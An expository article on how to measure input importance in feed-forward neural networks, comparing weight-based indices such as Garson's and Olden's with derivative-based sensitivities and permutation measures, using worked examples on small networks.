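# Measuring the importance of inputs in feed-forward neural networks, and why most methods are hard to apply to complex architectures

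## What a feed-forward network computes and what importance can mean

A feed-forward neural network is a function that uses many adjustable numbers to turn a list of input values into one or more output values. Signals pass through it in one direction, from the inputs to the outputs. People fit such networks to data when they want to predict something, such as tomorrow's weather from today's or the chance that a borrower will default, but do not know the formula that links it to the inputs. Measuring the importance of inputs means finding out which inputs a trained network's predictions depend on, and how heavily. The law sometimes requires this. For example, *A Target Permutation Test for Statistical Significance of Feature Importance* (2025) notes that a creditor in the United States who turns a consumer down must name the factors that weighed most in the decision.

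In a simple linear regression, the coefficients alone come close to showing how important each input is. In a network, each input affects the output through many numbers at once, none of which belongs to that input alone. The literature on measuring importance in networks goes back to an index that Garson published in 1991 and computed from a network's weights. In 2020, *NeuralSens*, by Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, listed ten techniques. They do not all measure the same thing, and some depend on the network's layout because they use its internal parts.

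### From inputs to output

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the simplest feed-forward network. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit sends its output to every unit in the next layer. A unit multiplies each input by a weight specific to that connection, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Two common activation functions are ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Without activation functions, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, however many layers it had.

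The units between the inputs and the outputs are the hidden units. Delicado (2022), in *Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning (IML)*, writes out the case of one hidden layer and one output. In slightly different letters, the network is

f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ φ( bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ )

Here xᵢ is the value of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, bⱼ is that unit's bias, and φ is the activation function. The inner sum runs over the inputs, and the outer sum runs over the hidden units. The weight from hidden unit j to the output is vⱼ, and the output's bias is c. A deeper network repeats the inner step, using the outputs of one hidden layer as the inputs to the next.

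The number of weights grows quickly. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained an MLP to forecast a simplified weather-like system with only three variables. Their network takes three inputs and has three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units, with about 13,000 weights and biases in total.

Training sets these numbers, usually starting from random values. It runs the training data through the network and measures the error, for instance the average squared difference between the outputs and the true values. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates, from the output layer backwards, how a small increase in each weight would change the error, and the training procedure moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. These steps are repeated many times. The procedure is designed only to lower the error, so it doesn't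 ensure that the weights are easy to interpret or that only one set of them gives a low error.

### Four questions that share a name

The importance of an input can mean any of four things: how fast the output changes when the input changes, how much of a particular prediction the input accounts for, how much the trained network's accuracy depends on the input, or how much less accurate a new network would be if trained without it.

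An input's *sensitivity* is how fast the output changes with that input at a given data point, measured by the partial derivative. An *attribution* divides one prediction among the inputs, relative to a baseline that is often an input of all zeros or the average case. Many methods aim for attributions that add up to the output minus the output at the baseline.

Sensitivity and attribution can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, even in a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x1 + 10x2. An extra unit of money in x2 adds 10 to the prediction and an extra unit in x1 adds 1.05, so the output is far more sensitive to x2. But if an investor has put 100,000 into x1 and 1,000 into x2, then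 relative to a baseline of zero, x1 contributes 105,000 to the predicted capital and x2 contributes 10,000. Sensitivities are useful for deciding where to invest a little more money, while attributions explain where the predicted capital comes from.

Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while attribution is measured in units of output, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) explains. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that sensitivity analysis explains a variation of the function but not its value. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no set of scores, one for each input, can satisfy even a weak formal version of sensitivity and also add up as attributions should. The reason is that a linear model with D inputs has D slopes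 and an intercept, and D scores cannot represent D + 1 numbers.

Neither sensitivity nor attribution depends on whether the prediction is right, so one can compute both without knowing the true answers. The other two questions are about error, and an input can score high on sensitivity but low on these. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026) notes of its own network that a steep local response to an input does not show that the network needs the input to be accurate overall.

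Researchers can test how much a trained network's accuracy depends on an input by corrupting that input, most often by shuffling its values across the data (permutation importance), and measuring how much the error rises. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) calls this dependence *model reliance*. Researchers can also test how much accuracy a new network would lose without the input by removing it from the data, training again and comparing the two errors. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) and much of the statistical literature call this procedure leave-one-covariate-out. Fisher and colleagues call the result *algorithm reliance*, because it compares two trained models and so cannot show how much either relies on the input.

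An input can matter a good deal to a trained model and not at all to the task, as happens when an input is duplicated. Let x1 and x2 be identical copies of one measurement with variance 1, let the true value be 2x1, and let the trained model be x1 + x2, which makes no errors. Shuffling x1 alone raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2. But if x1 is removed and the model is retrained, it learns 2x2, which makes no errors either. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) derives both measures for linear regression, where a number Δ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the inputs correlate. When the inputs have equal variance, the shuffling measure, on the paper's square-root scale, equals the input's coefficient times √2 times its standard deviation, regardless of the correlation. The retraining measure is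 roughly the coefficient times (1 − Δ), and it approaches zero as the inputs become copies of one another. Simulations in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) show a similar pattern for other kinds of model: measures that retrain give correlated inputs less importance, while measures that shuffle and predict again do not.

This happens on ordinary data too. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) fitted a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 inputs. Shuffling and retraining both ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the six most important inputs, but in different orders. Neither ranking is wrong, because the two procedures measure different things.

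When x2 duplicates x1, the models 2x1, 2x2 and x1 + x2 all predict perfectly, and chance may decide which of them training produces. Shuffling x1 raises their errors by 8, 0 and 2 respectively. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on an input among all models of a given class that predict about equally well. The three models also have different slopes, (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and no amount of data in which x1 equals x2 could distinguish them. Pizarroso and colleagues' claim that a network which predicts precisely enough will have the same derivatives, whatever its structure and training, can therefore hold when the inputs vary freely but not when one duplicates another.

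### Importance to a model is not an effect in the world

None of the four measures is the causal effect of an input on the quantity the network predicts. Suppose that x1 determines some quantity y, that x2 is a noisy copy of x1, and that a network receives only x2. The network will predict y well, and x2 will be the most important input by all four measures because it is the only one. But changing x2 in the world would not change y.

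A trained model can rely on an input that is not associated with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues give an example with two identical inputs, both independent of the outcome y, and the model x1 − x2. The difference is always zero, so the expected squared error is 1, the variance of y. Shuffling x1 breaks the match between the copies and raises the error to 3. In their simulation, a fitted linear model similarly contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2 for two nearly identical inputs unrelated to the target, and permutation importance marked both as relevant.

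Fisher and colleagues derive a formula that relates a model's reliance on a yes-or-no input to that input's conditional causal effects. Using the formula as evidence about causes requires assumptions about how the data arose, which cannot be obtained from a network's weights and outputs. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* makes the broader point that anyone who interprets a model instead of the data has to assume that the model's structure reflects the world.

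### Local and global, model-specific and model-agnostic

Two further distinctions sort the methods. A *local* importance concerns a single prediction, and a *global* one a whole dataset. Sensitivity and attribution are local by nature, and the two accuracy measures are global. One can make a global figure out of local ones by averaging, and the usual way is to average absolute values, so that positive and negative slopes do not cancel. The price is the sign: the average no longer shows whether the input pushes the output up or down. (Readers of the literature should watch the words here, since Ancona and colleagues write "local attribution" for sensitivity and "global attribution" for what most others simply call attribution, and apply both to single predictions.)

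A *model-specific* method needs access to the model's internals, such as its weights or layers. Delicado's definition adds that such methods apply to one kind of model and that their results are usually hard to compare with those for another kind. A *model-agnostic* method changes the inputs and observes only the outputs, so a user can replace the model and keep the method. Shuffling an input and retraining without it are both model-agnostic, but retraining also requires the training data and the means to train again.

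Derivatives don't fit neatly into either class. Ewald and colleagues count gradients among a model's internals, and a user who can only submit inputs and collect outputs can at best approximate them. But Delicado observes that backpropagation computes them easily even in complex architectures. Backpropagation is already used to train the network, so nobody has to derive a new formula for each design.

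### Why the inputs need a common scale

Suppose that one input is the depth of a river in metres, and that a hidden unit gives it a weight of 2. If the same depths are recorded in millimetres, the network needs a weight of 0.002 to compute the same function, and the slope of the output with respect to depth also falls by a factor of a thousand. Ranking inputs by raw weights or raw slopes could therefore move depth from the top of the list to the bottom, even though the predictions have not changed. This is why Pizarroso and colleagues tell users to normalise the inputs before computing derivatives.

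The usual remedy is to standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, as Higgs and colleagues did before they trained their network. Each slope then gives the change in output per standard deviation of the input, so slopes can be compared across inputs. However, these slopes also depend on the dataset, because an input that hardly varied in the data has a small standardised slope even if increasing it by one unit would change the output a lot.

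A change of units affects the other measures less. With a baseline of zero, a depth of 1.5 metres contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the hidden unit's sum, and the same depth in millimetres contributes 0.002 × 1,500 = 3. The shuffling measure of Bladen and colleagues multiplies a coefficient by a standard deviation, so the factor of a thousand cancels there too. Standardising does shift the zero point, however, so an attribution against an all-zero baseline compares a case with zero depth before the inputs are standardised and with the average depth afterwards.

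### The example network

A network small enough to compute by hand makes the differences between methods easier to see. It has three inputs, two hidden units with ReLU, and one output:

y = ReLU(2x1 + x2 + x3) − ReLU(2x1 − x2 + x3)

The weights into hidden unit 1 are 2, 1 and 1, and the weights into hidden unit 2 are 2, −1 and 1. The weights from the hidden units to the output are 1 and −1. All biases are zero, and the output unit has no activation function. The data consist of four points. A hidden unit is active at a point when its weighted sum is positive.

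| Point | x1, x2, x3 | Sum in unit 1 | Sum in unit 2 | Active units | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | both | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | unit 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| C | 0, −1, 0 | −1 | 1 | unit 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| D | −1, 0, 0 | −2 | −2 | neither | 0 − 0 = 0 |

x1 and x2 are already on the same scale over these points, since each takes the values 1, 0, 0 and −1 in some order. x3 is 0 at every point, although its weight into both hidden units is 1.

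The formula shows what each input does. When x2 is 0, the two weighted sums are equal and the output is 0, whatever the values of x1 and x3. When x2 is not 0, the output either has the same sign as x2 or is 0. The inputs x1 and x3 affect the output only through the sum 2x1 + x3. If this sum is below −|x2|, both hidden units are inactive and the output is 0. If it is above |x2|, both are active and the output is 2x2. In between, only one unit is active, and the output is x2 + (2x1 + x3) for positive x2 and x2 − (2x1 + x3) for negative x2. So x1 has the largest weight into both hidden units, but it has no effect on the output when x2 is 0. The output is 0 at both A and D, but at A the two units each produce 2 and cancel, while at D both produce 0.

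## Reading importance from the weights

The oldest methods for ranking a network's inputs use only its trained weights. An input can affect the output only through the connections that lead away from it, so the weights on those connections must contain some information about how much it matters. These methods need no data and no further runs of the network, and for a small network they can be calculated by hand. In the example network, each input reaches the output along two paths, one through each hidden unit. The two best-known indices start from the weights along such paths, but Garson's index ranks x1 first, while the index of Olden and colleagues gives x1 a score of zero.

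### Garson's index

Garson's index, which Goh described in more detail in 1995, divides each hidden unit among the inputs and then adds up the pieces. NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistics language R, includes a function for it. According to the function's source file, *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, the calculation for a network with one hidden layer and one output has four steps:

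1. For each path from an input i through a hidden unit j to the output, multiply the absolute values of the two weights, |wᵢⱼ| × |vⱼ|.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide each product by the sum of the products for all inputs. The result is the input's share of that unit.
3. Add up each input's shares over all hidden units.
4. Divide by the total, so that the scores of all inputs add up to 100%.

In the example network, the products for hidden unit 1 are 2, 1 and 1, so the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. Unit 2's weights differ only in sign, so its shares are the same, and Garson's index is 50% for x1 and 25% each for x2 and x3.

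By this measure x1 is twice as important as x2, yet x1 has no effect when x2 is 0. This happens because step 1 takes the absolute values of the weights, which discards their signs. When both units are active, the output is 2x2, which does not depend on x1 or x3. If the output weight of unit 2 were 1 instead of −1, the output in the same region would be 4x1 + 2x3, which does not depend on x2. Garson's index is 50%, 25% and 25% for both networks.

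### Olden's index

The connection-weight index keeps the signs. Olden and Jackson described it in 2002, and Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, recommended it after simulations in which it did best and Garson's index did worst. For one hidden layer and one output, the index of input i is

Oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

That is, one multiplies the two weights along each path and adds up the products, without taking absolute values or dividing by anything. On the example network this gives:

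| Input | Path through unit 1 | Path through unit 2 | Olden's index | Garson's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × (−1) = −2 | 0 | 50% |
| x2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | 2 | 25% |
| x3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 0 | 25% |

The disagreement comes entirely from cancellation. Raising x1 raises the weighted sums of both hidden units by the same amount, but the output layer subtracts one unit from the other, so the two effects on the output oppose each other. Raising x2 raises the sum in unit 1 and lowers the sum in unit 2, so after the subtraction both effects change the output in the same direction. Garson's index adds the sizes of the two effects even when they oppose each other.

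The sum was in use before it had this name. *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks* (Mak and Blanning, 1998) describes a measure by Yoon and colleagues with the same sum in its numerator. Yoon's measure divides this sum by a total over all inputs to give each input's relative contribution, while Olden's version leaves the sum in the units of the weights. The NeuralNetTools documentation for Olden's version, *Variable importance using connection weights*, therefore warns users to compare the values only within one model.

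### Two formulas under Garson's name

The output weight in Garson's calculation does less than it seems to. In step 2, |vⱼ| appears in every product for hidden unit j, so it cancels:

sᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| |vⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ| |vⱼ| = |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

The final score is the plain average of the shares sᵢⱼ over the hidden units, so a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it. NeuralNetTools computes this *unweighted* form.

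Other sources multiply each share by the output weight after the division, so that the weight survives:

Gᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ |vⱼ| / Σⱼ |vⱼ|

Mak and Blanning attribute this weighted form to Garson, as does *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, which applies it to a network with two outputs. The choice of form matters for that network because the unweighted form gives every output the same importances.

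Papers that apply the index disagree about Garson's original formula. The formula in *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites* contains no output weight, so it gives the same numbers as NeuralNetTools. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* says Garson's original algorithm is defective because it omits the output weight, and uses a "modified" version that includes it. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* gives a formula with squared weights and no output weight, which matches neither version.

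Chung's *What is Good Feature?* prints the weighted form without absolute values, which can lead to division by zero. In the example network, the shares in each hidden unit still add up to 1, but the output weights of 1 and −1 make the grand total 1 − 1 = 0, and the final step divides by that total.

On ordinary weights the two forms may differ only a little. In a small example from the NeuralNetTools documentation, two inputs have weights of 1.49 and 0.16 into one hidden unit and −0.19 and −0.16 into the other, and the hidden units have output weights of −0.52 and 0.81. The unweighted form gives the inputs 72% and 28%, and the weighted form gives 68% and 32%. Olden's index is −0.93 and −0.21, which ranks the inputs in the same order by magnitude, and the negative signs mean that both inputs push the output down. But readers can't reproduce the figures in a paper that reports "Garson's algorithm"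 without a formula.

### Rescaling a hidden unit

Each form of Garson's index fails a simple test that the other passes. Consider the network

y = ReLU(3x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 + 3x2)

The weights into the network's hidden units are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and both output weights are 1. Swapping x1 and x2 leaves the function unchanged, so a measure computed only from the network should give both inputs the same score, and all the indices do.

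If we multiply the weights into the first hidden unit by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the network still computes exactly the same function, because ReLU returns ten times as much when its argument is ten times as large. (If the unit had a bias, we would multiply that by 10 as well.) The shares within the unit are still 75% and 25%, but the weighted form now multiplies them by 0.1 instead of 1. The score of x1 becomes 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.325 and that of x2 becomes 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, or about 30% and 70% of the total.

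| Weights into the hidden units | Output weights | Function | Unweighted Garson | Weighted Garson | Olden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 1 and 1 | original | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 4, 4 |
| (30, 10) and (1, 3) | 0.1 and 1 | same as original | 50%, 50% | 30%, 70% | 4, 4 |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 0.001 and 1 | almost ReLU(x1 + 3x2) | 50%, 50% | 25%, 75% | 1.003, 3.001 |

Factors other than 10 can give x1 any score between 25% and 75% in the weighted form, although the function stays the same. All of these factors produce the same error on the training data, so the data give no basis for choosing between them. The factor a trained network ends up with depends on its random starting weights and on any penalty on large weights during training.

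The unweighted form passes this test but fails in the last row of the table. There, the first hidden unit has an output weight of 0.001 and hardly affects the output, so x2 matters about three times as much as x1, but the unweighted form still gives each input 50%. Olden's index gives sensible results in both cases because it multiplies the two weights on each path first, so a factor of 10 on one weight cancels a factor of 1/10 on the other.

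Rescaling is exact for ReLU and similar functions. When Garson's index was introduced, hidden units usually had S-shaped activation functions. For these, rescaling works only approximately, and only for units whose weighted sums stay small enough that the curve is nearly straight.

### A gradient without activation functions

Olden's index also has a clear mathematical meaning, which shows when to trust it. Take the formula for a network with one hidden layer and delete the activation function φ:

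f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ ( bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ )

Without its activation functions, the network is a linear function of its inputs, and raising xᵢ by one unit raises the output by Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, which is Olden's index. The indices of all the inputs therefore form the gradient of this linear network (the list of its partial derivatives with respect to the inputs). *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* similarly takes the contributions of the inputs directly from the model's linear coefficients when the activation functions are linear.

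With the activation functions in place, the partial derivative is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ φ′(zⱼ) vⱼ

where zⱼ is the weighted sum in hidden unit j, including its bias, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function at that sum. For ReLU the slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. Olden's index thus equals the true gradient wherever all hidden units are active. In the example network this happens at point A, where the output is 2x2 for small changes of the inputs. At B only unit 1 is active, and raising x1 from 0 to 0.1 raises the output from 1 to 1.2. Olden's score of zero for x1 is correct at A and wrong at B.

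For some networks, the index does not describe the function in any region of the input space. The network ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) computes the absolute value of x1. Its output depends entirely on x1, yet the index of x1 is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. The two hidden units are never active together, so the network without activation functions does not match the real one in any region. Garson's index would give x1 100% here, but only because x1 is the sole input.

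S-shaped activation functions cause a different error. A hidden unit that computes tanh(100x1) rises from almost −1 to almost 1 in a narrow band around zero and is nearly flat everywhere else. If the unit's output weight is 1, Olden's index for x1 is 100, but the output can never change by more than 2.

Olden's index extends to deeper networks by multiplying the weight matrices of all the layers together. The `olden` function in NeuralNetTools does this, and so does the R function that *Connection Weight method for neural network variable importance* documents. The result multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up these products. The weather network of Higgs and colleagues has three hidden layers, which give 128 × 64 × 64 = 524,288 paths from each input to each output. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers, a path carries a change in the input only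 if all three hidden units on it are active. If half the units in each layer are active at some data point, only one path in eight contributes to the gradient there, but Olden's index includes all eight. Each further layer with half its units active would halve that fraction. The matrix product is easy to compute at any depth, but the deeper the network, the less reason there is to expect the product to resemble the trained network's gradient.

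Networks with skip connections, which run from an input past a hidden layer, need an extra term. According to the NeuralNetTools documentation, `olden` adds the weights of connections from inputs to output, though the documentation advises caution because the original method did not cover them. However, in the published code, the line that adds these weights changes a variable that the function does not return, so the reported scores omit them.

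Mak and Blanning had criticised both Garson's and Yoon's measures in 1998 for leaving out the slope of the hidden units. Their remedy was to compute each hidden unit's slope at every training case, average the slopes, and put the average φ̄ⱼ back into the sum:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ φ̄ⱼ vⱼ

They then divided by the sum of the absolute values over all inputs. In the example network, each hidden unit is active at two of the four data points, so both average slopes are 0.5 and the scores are again 0%, 100% and 0%. If the data were only A and B, the average slopes would be 1 and 0.5, and the scores would be 33%, 50% and 17%. The measure now depends on where the data lie, as a description of a nonlinear function must, but it no longer uses only the weights. Averaging the slopes can also still hide opposite effects at different points.

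Mak and Blanning used judgements from 36 business students to try the three measures on a network that predicted whether a firm should launch a new product. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs and three hidden units. All three measures ranked the firm's position in its industry first. Mak and Blanning's measure and Yoon's ranked the cost of market development second, whereas Garson's ranked the firm's financial strength second. Financial strength had a large negative contribution through one hidden unit and a large positive one through another, so cancellation probably explains part of the difference. Three methods that did not involve a network (logistic regression, discriminant analysis and a decision tree) all ranked expected growth in demand first. The true importances were unknown, so the comparison cannot show which ranking was right.

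### Diagrams and other uses of the weights

A neural interpretation diagram, which Özesmi and Özesmi described in 1999, displays the weights as lines between the network's units instead of combining them. The R package NeuralNetTools draws positive weights in black and negative ones in grey, with thicker lines for larger weights, according to its overview on CRAN. To find the direction of an effect, the reader follows a path from an input to the output. If the path's two lines are the same colour, it raises the output when the input rises, and if they are different colours, it lowers the output.

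Some readers also look for interactions in these weights. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* gives the rule that inputs interact if weights of opposite sign connect them to the same hidden unit. This rule is fragile because it depends on how the data were recorded. If an input measures how empty a reservoir is instead of how full, all its weights change sign and the supposed interactions move to other units, although the network makes the same predictions. Diagrams also become unreadable quite quickly as networks grow. Drawing just the connections between the inputs and the three hidden layers of Higgs and colleagues' network would take 12,672 lines.

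A still simpler approach uses only the weights that leave each input. *Feature saliency measures* (1997), a survey of measures for feed-forward networks, calls this the weight-based philosophy and contrasts it with measures based on derivatives. On a forum run by SAS, the user rboire proposed adding up the absolute values of each input's first-layer weights and dividing by the total for all inputs. For the example network, this again gives 50%, 25% and 25%. In the rescaling demonstration, the shares change from 50% each to 31/44 and 13/44, or about 70% and 30%. This is the exact reverse of what happened to the weighted form of Garson's index, because enlarging a unit's incoming weights now increases the unit's influence on the scores instead of reducing it. A SAS employee replied that completely different sets of weights can produce the same model.

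Gedeon's measure, from *Data mining of inputs* (1997), carries shares through all the layers. At each layer, one takes the absolute weights into every unit and divides them by their sum, so that each unit's incoming shares add up to 1. One then multiplies the shares along each path and adds up the paths. With one hidden layer and one output, the formula is

Qᵢ = Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ| ) × ( |vⱼ| / Σₗ |vₗ| )

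This is identical to the weighted form of Garson's index, so Gedeon's measure fails the rescaling test in the same way and misses the same cancellations. In a deeper network, an input's score is still a weighted average of its shares in the units of the first hidden layer, and the later layers only set the weights of that average. Both first-layer units in the example network have shares of 50%, 25% and 25%, so Gedeon's measure would give the same scores however many layers followed them and whatever those layers computed.

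H2O, a machine-learning platform, uses Gedeon's method for its deep-learning models, according to its *Variable Importance* page. Answering a 2016 question in the forum thread *Variable importance Deep Learning*, a developer said that the code uses only the first two layers, for simplicity and speed. He argued that if the deeper layers did not need something, training would change the first two layers accordingly, but nothing in the training procedure guarantees this.

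Gedeon tested his measure on predicting forest type from satellite data, by removing randomly selected inputs. *Data mining of inputs* also raises a problem for every method in this family. An input that carries a small amount of unique information can matter more than one that has large weights but duplicates another input's information.

Chung later applied Gedeon's measure, Garson's index and Milne's signed variant of that index to a network with seven hidden layers, which classified anger as genuine or acted from six measurements of pupil size. As a reference, Chung retrained the network without each possible pair of inputs and ranked the inputs by the resulting errors. Two of Gedeon's top three inputs were also in the reference's top three, and Chung concluded that the measure was very effective. But three inputs picked at random from the six would match at least two of the reference's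 top three half the time. Milne's variant also matched two of the three, although its ranking was almost exactly the reverse of Gedeon's.

Rebelo de Sá's measure uses the history of the weights as well as their final values. Rebelo de Sá (2019), in *Variance-Based Feature Importance in Neural Networks*, assumes that training changes the weights of an important input more than those of an unimportant one. The method tracks the variance of every first-layer weight during training and combines it at the end with the final weights to give one score per input. To avoid storing every past value, it adapts Welford's algorithm, which keeps a running mean m and a running sum of squares S for each weight. When the weight takes its t-th value w, the updates are

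m_new = m + (w − m)/t  and  S_new = S + (w − m)(w − m_new)

Dividing S by t − 1 gives the variance so far. If a weight takes the values 0, 1 and 2, the mean ends at 1 and S at 2, so the variance is 1. If another weight starts at 2 and stays there, its variance is 0, although both weights have the same value in the finished network. The score therefore depends partly on how close the random starting weights were to the final ones, and it cannot be computed for a network whose weights were not tracked during training. Rebelo de Sá tested the measure on shallow and deep networks and found that its scores correlated strongly with the importances from random forests. Since a random forest is a different model with its own biases, this supports the measure only indirectly.

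### Testing whether an importance is more than chance

None of these indices shows how large a score could arise by chance. A network trained on pure noise still has weights, and Garson's index still divides 100% among its inputs. Olden and Jackson's 2002 paper therefore proposed a randomisation test:

1. Train many networks from different random starting weights. Keep the one that predicts best, together with its starting weights.
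2. Compute the product of the weights along each path in that network, the sum of the products for each input (Olden's index) and each input's share by Garson's method.
3. Shuffle the outcomes across the data, so that they no longer have anything to do with the inputs.
4. Train a network on the shuffled data from the same starting weights, and compute the same quantities.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for instance 999 times, and count how often a shuffled network gives a value at least as extreme as the original one.

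If 19 of the 999 shuffled networks reach the original value, the p-value is (19 + 1)/1,000 = 0.02, counting the original network among the thousand. Because the test also covers individual paths, researchers can use it to remove the lines in an interpretation diagram that do not differ from chance. The test requires the data and a thousand training runs, while the method without it requires only the finished weights.

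The test works better with Olden's index than with Garson's. Garson's shares add up to 100% in the shuffled networks too, so with three inputs they average 33%. In the example network, x2 has a share of only 25%, so a test for unusually large shares would find it insignificant, even though the output is always 0 without it. Olden's index has no fixed total, so one strong input does not lower the values of the others. But the test does not correct errors in the index. In the network that computes the absolute value of x1, Olden's index is 0, so the test would not find x1 significant however many shuffles were used.

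## Measuring importance with derivatives

Olden's index equals a network's true gradient only where all the hidden units are active. The partial-derivative method, in use since the mid-1990s, removes this restriction by keeping the activation functions when it computes the slope of the output with respect to each input at each data point. It therefore needs data as well as weights, and it produces a table of slopes, with a row for each data point and a column for each input, which the user has to summarise.

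### The chain rule, layer by layer

The derivative of the output with respect to an input follows from how each unit responds to small changes. If a signal entering a unit rises by a small amount, the unit's weighted sum z rises by that amount times the connection's weight. If z rises by a small amount, the unit's output rises by that amount times φ′(z), the slope of the activation function. For ReLU this slope is 1 or 0, and for tanh it is 1 − tanh²(z). To find the effect of an input on the output, one multiplies the weights and slopes along each path between them and adds the products.

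Matrices do this for all the paths at once. Let W₁ hold the weights into the first hidden layer, with a row for each unit and a column for each input, and let D₁ be a diagonal matrix of the units' slopes at the current data point. With the same notation for later layers, a network with two hidden layers has the Jacobian (the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input)

J(x) = D₃ W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

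Each further layer adds one weight matrix and one slope matrix on the left. If the output has no activation function, the leftmost D can be omitted. Pizarroso and colleagues write the same product in the opposite order because they treat a layer's values as a row instead of a column. Deleting every D leaves the product of the weight matrices, which is Olden's index for a deep network.

In the example network, W₁ has the rows (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 1), and W₂ is (1, −1). At point B only unit 1 is active, so D₁ has 1 and 0 on its diagonal. Multiplying W₂ by D₁ gives (1, 0), and multiplying that by W₁ gives the slopes (2, 1, 1). The same calculation at the other points gives (0, 2, 0) at A, (−2, 1, −1) at C and (0, 0, 0) at D.

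### Three summaries over a dataset

NeuralSens, the R package that Pizarroso and colleagues' article describes, reduces each input's column of slopes to three numbers. If sᵢ(xₙ) is the slope for input i at data point n, and there are N points, these are

- the mean, (1/N) Σₙ sᵢ(xₙ)
- the standard deviation of the slopes around that mean
- the root mean square, √( (1/N) Σₙ sᵢ(xₙ)² )

The package labels the last one "mean squared sensitivity", although the formula takes the square root. The three are not independent, because the square of the root mean square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation.

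Pizarroso and colleagues demonstrate the summaries on simulated data in which Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 plus a little noise. The inputs X1, X2 and X3 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and X3 has no effect on Y. Since the formula is known, so are the values that a perfect model would give:

| Input | True slope | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
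| X1 | 2·X1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| X2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network with ten hidden units came close to this after training. For X3 its slopes had a mean of −0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.030. (The article's text gives the mean for X2 as about 0.5, but its plots correctly show a negative effect.)

The mean and standard deviation should be read together. If both are near zero, the output hardly responds to the input. A mean away from zero with a standard deviation near zero indicates a linear effect, as for X2. A large standard deviation means that the slope varies between data points, so the input can be important even if the mean is near zero. For example, X1 has a mean derivative of 0 because raising it lowers Y when X1 is negative and raises Y when X1 is positive.

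The article gives a similar example from real data, a network that predicts Madrid's daily electricity demand. The slope for temperature is negative in winter, when warmer weather means less heating, and positive in summer, when it means more air conditioning. An average over the year would hide much of this, so NeuralSens also plots the slopes over time.

There is no settled threshold for how small the standard deviation must be before an effect counts as linear, and Pizarroso and colleagues call choosing one non-trivial. At the first two data points in their printout, the trained network's slopes for X2 are −0.45 and −0.35, although the true slope is −0.5 everywhere. Their rule that a non-zero standard deviation indicates a nonlinear relationship also needs qualifying, because the standard deviation cannot distinguish a curved effect from an interaction between two inputs. If Y = X1·X2,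 for example, the slope for X1 is X2, which varies across the data, yet the output is a straight line in X1 for any fixed X2.

### Why the summaries resemble the weight-based indices

Here are the slopes and summaries for the example network:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Slope at B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at C | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Slope at D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 0 |
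| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Root mean square | 1.41 | 1.22 | 0.71 |

The mean slopes are exactly half of Olden's scores of 0, 2 and 0, because both hidden units have an average slope of 0.5. With one hidden layer and a linear output, the mean slope equals the sum in Mak and Blanning's measure, which multiplies each path in Olden's sum by the average slope of its hidden unit.

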